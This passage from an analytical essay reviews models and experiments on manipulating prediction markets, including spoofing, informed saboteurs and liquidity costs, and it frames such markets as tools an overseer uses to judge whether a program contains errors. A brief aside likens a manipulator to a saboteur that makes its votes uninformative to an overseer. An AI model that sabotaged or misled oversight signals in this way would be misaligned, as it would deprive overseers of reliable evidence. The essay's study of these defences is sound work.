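The manipulator's order still moves the price in this model, by a fraction kλ/(1 + kλ) of the difference between its target and the target traders expected. In the example that fraction is one half, so a manipulator whose target is 0.69 above the expected one raises the price by about 0.35. *Rah Price Manipulators* also acknowledges that a manipulator who buys more raises the price if everyone else's actions are held fixed. Accuracy improves only on average, across all the targets the manipulator might have had.

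In the example, the mean squared error without a manipulator is 0.33, and with one it is 0.20. The second figure is an average over very different cases:

| How far the target is from what traders expected | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Exactly as expected | 0.08 |
| One standard deviation away | 0.20 |
| Two standard deviations away | 0.56 |

The price is less accurate with the manipulator than without one whenever the target is more than about 1.45 standard deviations from its average, which happens in roughly 15% of cases. Neither the traders nor an overseer who sees only the price can tell which cases these are.

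Even the average error can mislead if some errors matter more than others. Hanson's chapter in *Information Markets* gives the example of terrorists who push the price down hardest when they are planning their largest attacks. The market might predict attacks more accurately on average but miss the big ones more often, so the expected harm could rise even as the expected error falls. Hanson proposes having traders estimate the harm directly. For a program under review, they would trade a contract on how much damage its errors could do rather than on whether it contains one.

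### Would insiders be neutralised too?

One commenter on Hanson's blog post objected that the argument also implies that traders can keep an insider's information out of the price. Suppose a quick look at a question suggests a probability of 60%, thorough research suggests 65%, and one insider has secret evidence that the right figure is 64%. If other traders can stop a manipulator from moving the price to 66%, they should also be able to stop the insider from moving it to 64%, because they cannot tell the two apart. A reply beneath the comment said, "Ex post, it doesn't; ex ante, it does."

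Kyle's model supports this reply, though it also shows that the commenter was partly right. In a single case, a contract moves the price by the same λ whether the insider or the manipulator orders it. But the insider expects to profit from each contract, while the manipulator expects to lose. When market makers suspect a manipulator, they become more sceptical, so λ falls and the insider can profitably trade more. Over many cases, the insider's orders also agree with the truth, unlike the manipulator's.

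But a lone insider gets only half of the secret evidence into the price in one round of trading. The price would move from 65% to about 64.5% on average. More research by other people would not close the remaining gap, because they cannot discover what the insider knows. The blog post *prediction market manipulation* (2010) also accepts that observers find it very hard to tell an insider in a hurry from a manipulator. It argues that a manipulator can distort the price only for a while, because the distortion attracts people who trade against it.

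### A model in which accuracy stays the same

Another model of manipulation supports the claim that a manipulator does no harm, but not that it helps. *Reputation Markets* (Yan and Van Roy, 2008) models a market where users of a website trade contracts on how much advertising revenue a piece of content will earn. Any user can pay a fixed cost c to observe the content's quality, though some uncertainty about the revenue remains. The manipulator gains or loses in proportion to the content's reputation, and the users don't know which or by how much.

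All the users dislike risk to the same degree, a. In equilibrium, paying for the information must leave a user exactly as well off as doing without it. Yan and Van Roy show that this condition alone determines how accurate the price is:

error of someone who sees only the price / error of an informed user = e^(ac)

Both errors are standard deviations. If ac is 0.1, an estimate from the price has an error about 10.5% larger than an informed user's. Uncertainty about the manipulator's aim does not appear in the formula. More uncertainty makes the price less reliable at first, but this makes information more valuable, so users buy information until the price is as accurate as before.

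The two models disagree because different things limit how much an informed trader buys. In Kyle's model, traders hold back because their own buying moves the price. Extra noise reduces this effect, so a trader can profit more from the same gap between price and value, and new traders enter until the gap is smaller than it was. In Yan and Van Roy's model, each user is too small to affect the price and holds back only out of risk aversion, so extra noise doesn't change how much a given gap is worth to them.

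A small oversight market with a few large traders is closer to Kyle's assumptions, and a large public market with many cautious bettors is closer to Yan and Van Roy's. Yan and Van Roy's model cannot be used to predict what happens when a manipulator is removed entirely. Without one, the price would reveal the users' information for free, so nobody would pay for it and no equilibrium would exist.

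### What the result assumes

Hanson and Oprea's result holds only if the manipulator's orders are unrelated to the truth, traders correctly estimate the manipulator's average aim, the traders who correct the price have enough money, people can buy information, and bets pay out according to the truth. The simplified model shows how much the result depends on each condition.

An informed saboteur violates the premise that the orders are unrelated to the truth. Suppose the noise is 1, two traders are informed, and a saboteur sells one contract for every unit the true value is above p₀ and buys when it is below. Even if everyone knows this strategy, the remaining variance rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The informed traders' profits also rise, so a third trader pays the 0.19 and enters. This lowers the remaining variance to 0.37, which is still higher than the 0.33 without the saboteur. A fourth trader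 would not earn quite enough to cover the cost.

Having many informed traders limits the damage. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2017) extends Kyle's model to noise traders whose orders are related to the asset's value. As the number of informed traders grows, the price comes to reflect everything they know, even if the noise traders tend to buy when the value is low and sell when it is high. In that case the price still omits any information that only the noise traders' orders contain. An informed saboteur in such a market can therefore keep only its own evidence out of the price.

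This loss matters if the manipulator would otherwise have been an honest trader. The model adds a manipulator without removing an informed trader, but the people with a stake in a verdict often know the most about it. Chen et al. analysed traders who have private information and also an outside reason to care about the price. If the outside reason is strong enough, these traders act the same way whatever their information, so other traders cannot infer it from their actions.

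Traders must also judge the manipulator's average target correctly. In the example with k = 5, the price is off on average by half the amount they misjudge it. Misjudging the target by 0.5 raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.26, and misjudging it by about 0.73 cancels the benefit of having the manipulator. An automated market maker cannot discount an expected bias because its formula is fixed, so other traders have to correct for the bias by betting against the manipulator.

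Informed traders need money, and a willingness to risk it, to trade more when noise increases. Kyle notes that noise would no longer be harmless if the insider disliked risk. Suppose the noise doubles but the two informed traders can afford only the orders they placed before. The remaining variance then doubles, from 1/3 to 2/3. Two more traders with the same budgets would find it worthwhile to enter, but they would only bring the variance back to 1/3. Hanson thinks this problem is small for most prediction markets, because a few wealthy participants, or many with less money, can absorb the risk. Whether they can depends on how much the manipulator is willing to spend. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in the laboratory that well-funded manipulators can destroy a market's ability to inform.

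The manipulator's losses must also reach the people who do the research, because money that stays with market makers does not pay anyone to investigate. In Kyle's model, market makers earn nothing on average, so informed traders receive everything that noise traders lose. But Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) measured Kyle's price impact in 41.6 million prediction-market trades and found that bettors bought too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly settled "no". Their losses helped market makers cover what they lost to informed traders. In markets about a single person or company, where informed trades moved prices more, market makers earned twice as much per contract as in broader markets.

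If nobody can buy the relevant information, the number of informed traders stays the same, so the manipulator doesn't change how accurate the price is. Siemroth criticises most existing models for assuming that traders have good information, which makes it unsurprising that prices in those models are accurate.

New traders help less if their information is poor. In Dridi and Germain's equations, a trader whose signal has error variance τ times the variance of the true value adds 1/(1 + 2τ) as much as a perfectly informed trader. If the error varies as much as the value, three such traders add as much as one perfectly informed trader. The equations also imply that every added trader makes the price more informative if the quality of each signal is fixed and the traders' errors are independent, although Dridi and Germain state that a larger number of informed traders does not always have this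 effect. If all the new traders consult the same source, the price can at best match that source's estimate, including its mistakes.

Finally, the bets must pay out according to the truth. The Bitcoin traders whom Dai and colleagues studied could profit by moving the price that decided their contracts. In the researchers' model, such contracts make Bitcoin trading more liquid but its price less informative, so extra trading does not improve accuracy by itself. A similar problem arises without any dishonesty when an overseer has no tests to run and a reviewer's later ruling settles the contract. Informed traders then profit by predicting the ruling. If the reviewer is likely to miss an error, a trader who has found it will probably lose money by betting that it exists, and a manipulator who pushes the price away from the likely ruling only attracts more people who are good at predicting the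 reviewer.

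## When traders know that a manipulator may be present

In the model of Hanson and Oprea, a manipulator does not bias the price on average because the other traders expect the manipulation and correct for it. Whether real traders do this depends on what they know about the manipulator. A trader who knows only that one is present can treat the price as less reliable, but cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. A trader who knows which way the manipulator wants to push the price can subtract the expected push, and one who knows which trader is the manipulator can ignore its orders and trust the rest.

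Traders discount the price less accurately when they are unsure whether a manipulator is present. Suppose a manipulator would raise the price by 0.10 if traders made no adjustment, and traders think there is a 50% chance that one is present. If they cannot tell from the orders, the best they can do is subtract 0.05. The price then ends up 0.05 too high if there is a manipulator and 0.05 too low if there isn't.

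### A market with announced manipulators

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested how traders respond to manipulators. They recruited 96 students for eight sessions of twelve traders each. The students traded an asset that would turn out to be worth 0, 40 or 100. In four of the sessions, the experimenters paid half the traders extra for a high median price and told everyone about it, so all the traders knew that manipulators were present and which way they would push the price.

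The market followed a design that the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published in 1988, in which each trader learns one value that the asset does not have. If the asset is worth 0, half the traders learn that it is not worth 40 and the other half learn that it is not worth 100. No trader can work out the value without combining both pieces of information.

Trading can in principle reveal the asset's value. If 0, 40 and 100 are equally likely, a trader who has ruled out 40 values the asset at 50, one who has ruled out 100 values it at 20, and one who has ruled out 0 values it at 70. When nobody will pay between 50 and 70, traders can infer that nobody has ruled out 0, so the asset must be worth 0. Traders who miss this inference and rely only on their own clues will bid the price up to 50.

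The manipulators tried to raise the price by bidding higher. The traders without a bonus compensated by accepting lower prices, with a median of 55 against 60.9. The squared error of the price was 89 points lower in the sessions with manipulators, which is small compared with the mean squared error of about 1,430 that traders would produce if they relied only on their own clues. The difference was also far from significant (p = 0.74). If manipulators had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in four.

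This supports the claim that the manipulators did no detectable harm, but not the claim that they improved the price. With four sessions of each kind, the experiment could detect only very large effects. If each session counts as one observation, a standard rank test finds a significant difference only when all four sessions of one kind are more accurate than all four of the other. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or moderate harm.

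Hanson and Oprea's theory does not predict an improvement in this experiment, because everyone knew which way the manipulators would push, and each trader received one free clue and could not buy another. The lower acceptance prices are more useful, because they are direct evidence that traders discount a bias they know about.

### A design that failed to replicate

A manipulator can do little damage to a price that was already uninformative, so the comparison also depends on how well the market worked without manipulators. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) lists the 2006 experiment among several that used a single-asset version of Plott and Sunder's design and found substantial mispricing.

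They then repeated two of Plott and Sunder's market designs, including the single-asset one, with a preregistered plan and four times as much data as the original study. They compared prices with two predictions, the value implied by all the clues together and the price that would result if traders used only their own clues. Plott and Sunder had found that prices were closer to the pooled value. In the replication, prices were closer to the one based on separate clues (p = 0.048), and experienced traders did no better.

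Corgnet and colleagues calculated that someone who was 90% sure beforehand that such markets pool their traders' information should have been 99% sure after the original study and less than 2% sure after the replication. The calculation assumes that any effect is as large as the original study suggested, so these markets may still pool information to some extent.

This weakens the 2006 result on accuracy much more than the result on discounting. It also suggests another way discounting could have made prices more accurate. With values of 0, 40 and 100, traders who rely on their own clues set prices of 50, 70 and 70. These prices average 63, but the asset is worth 47 on average. If fear of manipulators makes traders less willing to pay, prices may move closer to the asset's average value even if no one learns more about the asset.

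Corgnet and colleagues then tried a market with a separate contract for each possible outcome and paid every trader the same amount for a winning contract. This time prices were closer to the pooled value in all eight sessions. Most real prediction markets have this structure, so the failed replication does not imply that they work badly. Corgnet and colleagues ask for independent replication of this result too, because Plott and Sunder's once looked just as convincing.

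### Observers who forecast from the market

An overseer usually reads a market's price without trading, so it also matters whether manipulators can mislead observers. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some traders according to what observers came to believe. *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, by Tila and Porter, describes the experiment in detail and extends it.

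Eight traders bought and sold tickets that were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a clue that was right two times out of three. Five observers without clues watched every bid, offer and sale as it happened, then predicted the ticket's value. They earned 250 for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. In the sessions with manipulators, four of the eight traders had a target of 0 or 100 and could earn up to 200 more if the observers' average prediction came close to it. The target changed between rounds and matched the true value about half the time.

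The manipulators raised the average price by 7 points when their target was 100, but did not move it when their target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. The forecasts were also better than the prices, so the observers did more than copy the last price.

Tila and Porter's analysis of the same sessions is less reassuring. They counted a forecast as accurate if it matched what someone who had seen all eight clues would forecast. By this measure, forecasts should improve as the clues become more one-sided, but they improved less when manipulators were present (p = 0.006).

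Tila and Porter also showed new participants a chart of past prices from the same sessions, without the live bids and offers. Some predicted alone and others in groups of three. The table shows the accuracy that their estimates imply when six of the eight clues point the same way.

| Forecasters | No manipulators | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals watching live trading | 74% | 68% |
| Individuals with a price chart | 69% | 53% |
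| Groups of three with a price chart | 60% | 51% |

When manipulators were present, neither individuals nor groups who relied on the chart forecast measurably better than a coin toss, however strong the clues were. Group discussion did not protect them from manipulation, and it made their forecasts worse when there were no manipulators.

The live orders probably helped because they showed signs of the manipulation. Bids were significantly higher when the manipulators' target was 100, and offers to sell were significantly lower when it was 0. An observer who saw unusually high bids could therefore guess the direction of the manipulation without being told. A price chart leaves out most of this evidence. Deck and colleagues also found that outstanding bids and offers remained informative, even though well-funded manipulators misled forecasters in their study. An overseer who relies on a market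 should therefore look at the orders as well as the price.

### Markets under suspicion

In these experiments everyone knew that manipulators were present. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, compared this with markets where people could only suspect it. They ran 14 sessions, and in each one eight traders and four managers took part in 14 successive markets. The managers had to choose a policy, and the right choice depended on which of three states was true.

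The traders bought and sold three contracts, one for each state. The contract for the true state paid 10 and the others paid nothing. Half the traders learned that one of the two false states was false, and the other half learned that the other was. This market structure worked well for Corgnet and colleagues, so manipulators had an informative price to damage.

The managers saw the prices of all sales, but not the open bids and offers, and then voted. The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only if the chance that it is right is at least 62.5%.

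In 112 of the 196 markets, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They would earn 1,000 if the managers adopted the policy for a state that the two knew to be false. In seven sessions the experimenters announced before each market whether it contained manipulators. In the other seven, everyone except the potential manipulators knew only that each market had a 50% chance of containing manipulators.

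| | No manipulators, announced | No manipulators, unannounced | Manipulators, announced | Manipulators, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes for a different policy | 8% | 11% | 30% | 21% |
| Votes for the status quo | 2% | 13% | 11% | 21% |
| Markets in which managers adopted the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |

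Two manipulators among eight traders were enough to make prices much less reliable. Announcing them helped the other traders only a little. The highest price was on the true state in 42 of 56 markets with announced manipulators and 38 of 56 with unannounced ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Manipulation was also profitable. The manipulators earned 605 units on average when the experimenters announced them and 667 when they did not, compared with the roughly 250 they would have earned by doing nothing if the managers had adopted the right policy.

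Unlike Hanson, Oprea and Porter, Choo and colleagues found that manipulators made the market less accurate. People's knowledge of the manipulators may explain this, but so may two other differences between the experiments. Choo and colleagues started with a market that worked, so it had more accuracy to lose. Their manipulators also always promoted a state they knew to be false. In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's 2006 experiment, the manipulators wanted a high price whatever the asset was worth, so they pushed the price towards the truth when the asset was worth 100.

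Suspicion also did harm in markets without manipulators. The highest price was equally reliable whether or not the managers knew that no manipulators were present, but managers who did not know followed it less often and voted for the status quo more often. Always following the highest price would have earned them 374 units on average, whereas their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. The statistical evidence for this loss of trust is moderate, because the rise in status quo votes was significant (p = 0.045) but the fall in votes for the right policy was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

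Even in the markets with manipulators, managers would have done better to follow the highest price unless the second-highest was close behind. This rule would have earned them between 180 and 230 units when manipulators were announced, and between 130 and 175 when they were not. Their actual votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have had by always choosing the status quo.

Caution alone cannot explain this, because a cautious manager would choose the status quo, and many managers voted for a policy that the prices did not indicate. If the highest price indicates the correct policy 75% of the time, either of the other two policies is correct at most 25% of the time, so voting for one loses at least 200 units on average. The managers learned the true state after every market, but their voting did not improve over the session.

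These figures treat each manager's vote as if it alone had decided the policy. The most popular option actually won, with ties going to the status quo, and this rule prevented some of the mistakes. The policies the group adopted were worth about 143 units on average with announced manipulators and 113 with unannounced ones, so the group did slightly better than the status quo.

### The two effects of disclosure

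Disclosing a manipulator lets traders discount its bias, which can improve the price. But it can also make the people who use the price trust it less, so they don't benefit from the improvement. Choo and colleagues found signs of both effects. Prices were slightly better when the experimenters announced the manipulators, but managers voted against the policy the price favored in 30% of cases, compared with 21% when they only suspected manipulation.

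The announcement still helped on balance. Managers who knew that manipulators were present chose the status quo less often, and the policies they adopted were worth about 30 units more on average. With seven sessions of each kind, this difference may be due to chance. The announcement helped more in markets without manipulators, where the adopted policies were worth about 355 units with it and 281 without it. Most of the benefit of disclosure in this experiment therefore came from assuring people that a market had no manipulators. An overseer can honestly give that assurance only if it can vouch for every participant.

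People may also trust the less effective procedure. Choo and colleagues cite experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which some participants had a reason to manipulate the result. Markets performed better than group discussions in these experiments, but participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

Readers might trust a price more if they are told which way a manipulator is pushing it, and not only that a manipulator is present, because they could then adjust the price instead of rejecting it. The three experiments do not test this. Hanson, Oprea and Porter announced the manipulators' presence and direction together. Oprea and colleagues changed the direction between rounds but did not compare sessions in which people knew it with sessions in which they did not. Choo and colleagues varied only what people knew about the manipulators' presence. None of the three tested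 whether it helps to reveal which traders are the manipulators, or whether uncertainty about a manipulator's target can improve accuracy, as Hanson and Oprea predicted.

Overseers who cannot find out whether a manipulator is present can still check how far apart the prices are. When the highest price was at least four times the second-highest, it was on the true state in 14 of 15 markets with announced manipulators and in 11 of 13 with unannounced ones. Managers could have followed the market in those cases and kept the status quo in the rest. They had some sense of which markets to trust. In the four sessions where prices had always been right despite the manipulators, 75% to 88% of their votes followed the highest price, compared with 34% to 69% in the other ten. But in five of the 14 sessions, always following the highest price in the manipulated markets would have earned less than keeping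 the status quo.

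## Manipulators who know the truth and have money

In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator doesn't know the truth and loses money to traders who do. The manipulators in the laboratory markets described so far also bore their own trading losses, so they had a reason not to push the price too far. When a market had several manipulators, each could save money by letting the others move the price.

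Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. They had in mind a wealthy terrorist who has planned an attack, wants only to mislead the authorities, and does not care how much he loses by trading. Senator Wyden raised a similar case in 2003.

### An experiment tilted towards the manipulator

The market resembled that of Oprea and colleagues, with eight traders, a share worth 100 or 0, and private clues that were right two times out of three. Each trader had 300 units of cash in each of 20 three-minute periods. If n of the eight clues point to 100, the best estimate of the share's value is

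100 / (1 + 2^(8 − 2n))

The estimate is 80 with five such clues and 94.1 with six. A market that pooled all the clues would trade at the corresponding estimate.

Forecasters without clues again watched the live trading, then divided 100 units between the two outcomes. The payoffs rewarded them for betting in line with their confidence. Putting 85 on one outcome was the best choice for someone about 80% sure of it, and earned 71 if that outcome was right and 15 if it was wrong. An even split earned 50 either way.

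In the manipulation session, one manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 periods. The manipulator knew the share's true value and held 1,200 units, a third of the cash in the market. Its pay depended only on how much the forecasters bet on the wrong outcome, not on its own trading gains or losses. The other participants knew a manipulator might be present, but not in which periods. Because a manipulator also adds money to the market, Deck and colleagues ran another session with no manipulator, in which eight ordinary traders had the same total cash, 450 units each.

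| Correlation with the best estimate | Baseline | Extra cash | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Bets of novice forecasters | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.37 |
| Bets of experienced forecasters | – | – | −0.03 |
| Bets of forecasters who had been traders | – | – | 0.08 |

The extra cash made little difference by itself. With a manipulator in the market, the price stopped tracking the clues. Its average stayed between 46 and 72 in every period, even when the clues pointed strongly one way. The novices' bets had a correlation of −0.51 with the share's true value (p = 0.023), which suggests that they would have done better to ignore the market. Experience helped only by removing this negative correlation, as the other two groups' bets were unrelated to the true value.

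The manipulators varied their tactics, so an overseer could not have recovered the truth by assuming the opposite of what the price indicated. In the last four periods with a manipulator, the manipulator pushed the price away from the truth twice, pushed it towards the truth once, and kept it flat once. The most consistent effect was to keep prices closer to 50. This resembles the saboteur who makes its votes uninformative because it expects the overseer to reverse them.

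These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so a single group of eight traders produced all the prices in the manipulation session, and an unusually weak group could have produced a similar result. Even if each period counts as an independent observation, the difference between 0.59 and 0.02 is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.06). The manipulators were four of the better traders from the earlier sessions, and they faced eight beginners. The design was "purposefully slanted in the manipulator's favor" because Deck and colleagues wanted to find out whether manipulation could succeed at all.

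Their 2011 working paper also contains an inconsistency. Some forecasters in the manipulation session had taken part in an earlier one, so the experimenters reordered the periods and swapped the outcomes. A share that had been worth 0 was now worth 100, and the clues changed to match. But the reported correlation of 0.02 between price and best estimate matches the period-by-period prices only if the original outcomes are used. With the swapped outcomes, it is about −0.02. Prices were uninformative either way, but if the same error affected the novices' correlation, it should be +0.51 instead of −0.51. The claim that manipulation left forecasters with no useful price is therefore better supported than the claim that it actively misled the novices.

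### Who pays whom

Deck and colleagues' manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active. The researchers had expected them to lose money, although the manipulators had no reason to avoid losses. Ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their cash, or about 27 units each. Since trading only moved money between participants, the manipulator gained about 216 units per period, a return of 18%.

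A manipulator who knows the truth can mislead people and make money from the same trades. Suppose a share is worth 0. The manipulator buys four shares at 55, and other traders take this as evidence that the share is worth 100 and raise their bids. The manipulator then sells them six shares at 65, slowly enough to keep the price up. It has paid 220 and received 390, and it owes nothing on the two extra shares it sold because they are worthless. The price is still too high when trading ends.

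The optimistic theory depends on money flowing the other way. In the simplified version of Hanson and Oprea's model, informed traders earned most of their money from the manipulator, but in this experiment the manipulator earned money from the traders who should have corrected the price. Traders who lose 9% in every period have a reason to leave the market, while a manipulator who makes money can keep manipulating the price indefinitely.

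But the 9% loss applies to a trader with one weak clue. Someone who had learned the share's true value could have traded at a price near 57 and earned roughly 43 units a share by buying or 57 by selling, depending on that value. Manipulation therefore left a large reward for good information, but traders had no way to buy it. The experiment shows what can happen when the traders who might correct a price have only weak clues, as reviewers in an oversight market would if they could not run the tests. It does not test whether a large reward for good information would attract enough research to correct the price.

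### A robot trader with no information

A manipulator can also profit without knowing the truth. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, added a simple computer program to markets of twelve students. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 with equal probability. Soon after trading opened, the program bought ten of the students' 48 shares by bidding slightly above the best standing bid. It then sold those ten and the four it already held before the close, whatever the price. The students knew that an uninformed computer was trading but did not know its strategy.

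The experiment was much larger than that of Deck and colleagues, with 432 students in 36 sessions. In some sessions, either six or all twelve students learned one value that the asset did not have. In others, four students learned its exact value and the other eight learned nothing.

The robot raised the average price only when the asset was worth 125 and four insiders knew it. The average price was then 303 with the robot and 234 without it (p = 0.046). Uninformed traders could mistake the robot's early purchases for those of an insider who knew the value was high. When nobody had complete information, a large early buyer was less convincing. By the end of trading, the price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it, which is not a significant difference.

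One significant result in nine comparisons is weak evidence by itself. But Veiga and Vorsatz had already found a similar effect in a market with three insiders and half as many shares per trader, where the robot also raised the final price.

The table shows what each kind of trader earned per round. A trader who never bought or sold would have earned 1,367 on average.

| Who had information | Robot | Uninformed, with robot (without) | Informed, with robot (without) |
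|---|---|---|---|
| Six, partial | 1,465 | 1,230 (1,317) | 1,487 (1,416) |
| All twelve, partial | 1,502 | – | 1,355 (1,367) |
| Four, complete | 1,391 | 1,238 (1,274) | 1,618 (1,552) |

The robot earned more than the no-trade figure in every version, but most of its advantages over other groups were not statistically significant. It made money even where it had no measurable effect on the price, so profit alone does not show that a trader has manipulated a market.

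In markets where only some students had information, the informed students tended to earn more when the robot was present. This is the direction Hanson and Oprea predict, and the higher earnings could encourage research. But the uninformed students paid for both the informed students' gains and the robot's. Partly informed students could also earn less with the robot present. When all twelve had partial information and the asset was worth 125, those who knew only that it was not worth 375 earned an average of 5 with the robot and 339 without it.

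In an oversight market, this arrangement would last only as long as uninformed participants kept losing money. If they left, the manipulator would have to trade against people who knew more than it did and might then lose money, as the theory assumes.

### Traces in the trading record

The simplest warning sign in Deck and colleagues' experiment was a high number of trades. Periods with an active manipulator averaged 25.6 trades, compared with 16.1 in the others. Part of this difference comes from the manipulator's money, because the session with extra cash averaged 19.2 trades and the baseline 12.6. An overseer who treated more than 22 trades as suspicious would have caught 11 of the 16 manipulated periods and raised a false alarm in 5 of the other 44. That cut-off comes from the same data, so it would probably do worse in a new market.

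Volume is a less reliable guide in public markets, where people inflate it for other reasons. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of the all-time trading volume on Polymarket, a large online prediction market, looks like wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves.

Deck and colleagues also examined the balance of orders, which is the number of outstanding bids minus the number of outstanding offers to sell. The manipulators took part in 57.4% of trades but placed only 22.0% of the bids and offers, so they had more influence on the price than on this balance. The researchers report the following averages:

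| | Share worth 0 | Share worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | −1.92 | 1.84 |
| Manipulator | −4.00 | −1.88 |

On these figures, the balance still distinguished between the two outcomes when a manipulator was present (p = 0.043), whereas the average price did not. But an observer would need to know what balance was normal, because a balance of about −1.9 indicated a worthless share in an ordinary period and a share worth 100 in a manipulated one. The observer would therefore have to detect the manipulator, perhaps from the volume, before interpreting the orders.

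The inconsistency over the swapped outcomes affects this result. The prices and volumes reported with these averages also match the period-by-period data only under the unswapped outcomes. If the shares had the values described in Deck and colleagues' design, the two figures in the bottom row should change places, and the balance pointed the wrong way on average.

Some separate evidence favours the order book. Among the 30 forecasters in the manipulation session, the five who earned most raised their bets when bids increased relative to offers and paid little attention to prices. The five who earned least followed prices and moved against the orders. This comparison is only suggestive because it selects forecasters after their results are known, but the top earners in the other two sessions had also used the orders this way.

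Tila and Porter's comparison of live trading with price charts is better evidence that a summary is not enough. Their chart included the last bid and the last offer before the close but not the history of the orders, and forecasters who used it did no better than a coin toss. Tila and Porter chose this test because real prediction markets usually show the public only prices and volumes.

The live record helped in that experiment even though the manipulators distorted bids and offers more than prices, the opposite of what Deck and colleagues describe. An overseer therefore cannot know in advance which part of the record a manipulator will leave undistorted. It is safer to keep the whole record, including when each order was placed, who placed it and whether they later withdrew it.

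### Fake orders

Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit people's trust in bids and offers. Placing orders to mislead others rather than to trade is called spoofing. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated this in a market where some traders used the list of outstanding orders to predict prices and others ignored it. The traders who used the list made prices more accurate when there was no spoofer, but simple fake orders were enough to mislead them. When traders could change their strategies in response, fewer used the list, but some still did, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

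Wang and colleagues propose hiding the orders closest to the current price from traders. This makes it harder for a spoofer to place a convincing fake order without risking that somebody accepts it. They also tested a strategy in which traders ignore orders at the prices where fakes are most likely. An overseer could hide some orders from traders and still keep a full record for its own analysis. Simulations in *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggest that spoofing is much less profitable in liquid markets.

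### Records of real markets

Outsiders often get a less complete record than these experiments provided. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) analysed 30 billion events from 52 days of Polymarket's public order feed. The feed shows which side of the order book changed, but not whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. Inferring this from the feed produces mostly noise. The blockchain records of completed trades do include this information, so an observer has to combine the two sources.

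The direction of trades helps show how far to trust a price. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) covers 1.2 billion trades in 1.3 million markets. It reports larger squared forecast errors in markets that scored higher on a measure of "toxic" order flow, meaning trades by people who probably know more than those on the other side. Neither necessarily causes the other, since hard questions may produce both inaccurate prices and large differences in what people know. The measure could still help an overseer decide which prices to check, but mistakes about who started each trade distort it severely.

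A good record also has to reach someone who will use it. Deck, Hao and Porter (2015), in *Do Prediction Markets Aid Defenders In A Weak-Link Contest?*, had an attacker divide five tokens between two targets while a defender divided six. The defender won ties but had to hold both targets. Five traders each saw where one of the attacker's tokens had gone, then traded a share whose value depended on the total. Together they knew the attacker's whole plan, and a defender who knew it could have won every time. The market contained reliable information about the plan and had no paid manipulator, yet defenders who could watch it won no more often than those who could not.

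## Liquidity and the number of counter-traders

Counter-traders can reverse a manipulator's price change only if they have enough money, and most will try only if it is profitable. When an automated market maker sets the prices, an overseer can calculate before trading opens how much money they would need and how much profit they would make.

### Payments under the logarithmic rule

The logarithmic market scoring rule, which Begin and colleagues used, began as a way to pay a single forecaster. The forecaster gives a probability for each outcome and receives a fixed sum plus b times the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who wants the highest expected payment does best by reporting an honest estimate. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned this into a market. Anyone may replace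 the current estimate, provided they pay the previous forecaster's score in exchange for their own. A trader who moves the price of "error" from p to q therefore gains or loses

b ln(q / p) if the program contains an error

b ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it does not

Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, explain that buying contracts from an automated market maker leads to the same gains and losses. The trader pays the possible loss in advance, as the price of the contracts.

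The market maker's total cost depends only on the opening and final prices, not on the number of trades between them, because each trader covers the payment owed to the previous one. A market with two outcomes that opens at 0.50 can cost the overseer at most b ln 2, or 69.3 dollars when b is 100.

### The cost of an attack and of its correction

Suppose the true chance of an error is 50%, b is 100, and a manipulator pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.90. This takes about 220 "error" contracts, which cost 160.9 dollars. The manipulator gains 58.8 dollars if there is an error and loses all 160.9 dollars if there isn't, so it loses 51.1 dollars on average.

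To return the price to 0.50, counter-traders must buy the same number of "no error" contracts. These start at 10 cents each, so the total cost is 58.8 dollars, and the counter-traders earn 51.1 dollars on average. This equals the manipulator's expected loss, because the market maker breaks even once the price is back where it started. If nobody corrects the price, the market maker earns the 51.1 dollars on average instead, so the overseer who funds it can expect to profit from a misleading price.

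If each counter-trader has 10 dollars, it takes six of them to restore the price.

| Counter-trader | Spends | Price afterwards | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.81 | 25.9 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.74 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.60 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

The first counter-trader earns half of the total reward and the last earns 40 cents. If checking the program costs 5 dollars, only the first three can cover their costs, and the price stays at 0.67. A single trader with 58.8 dollars would have to check the program only once and could keep the whole reward. Splitting the same money among more people therefore makes a full correction less likely if each has to pay for their own check.

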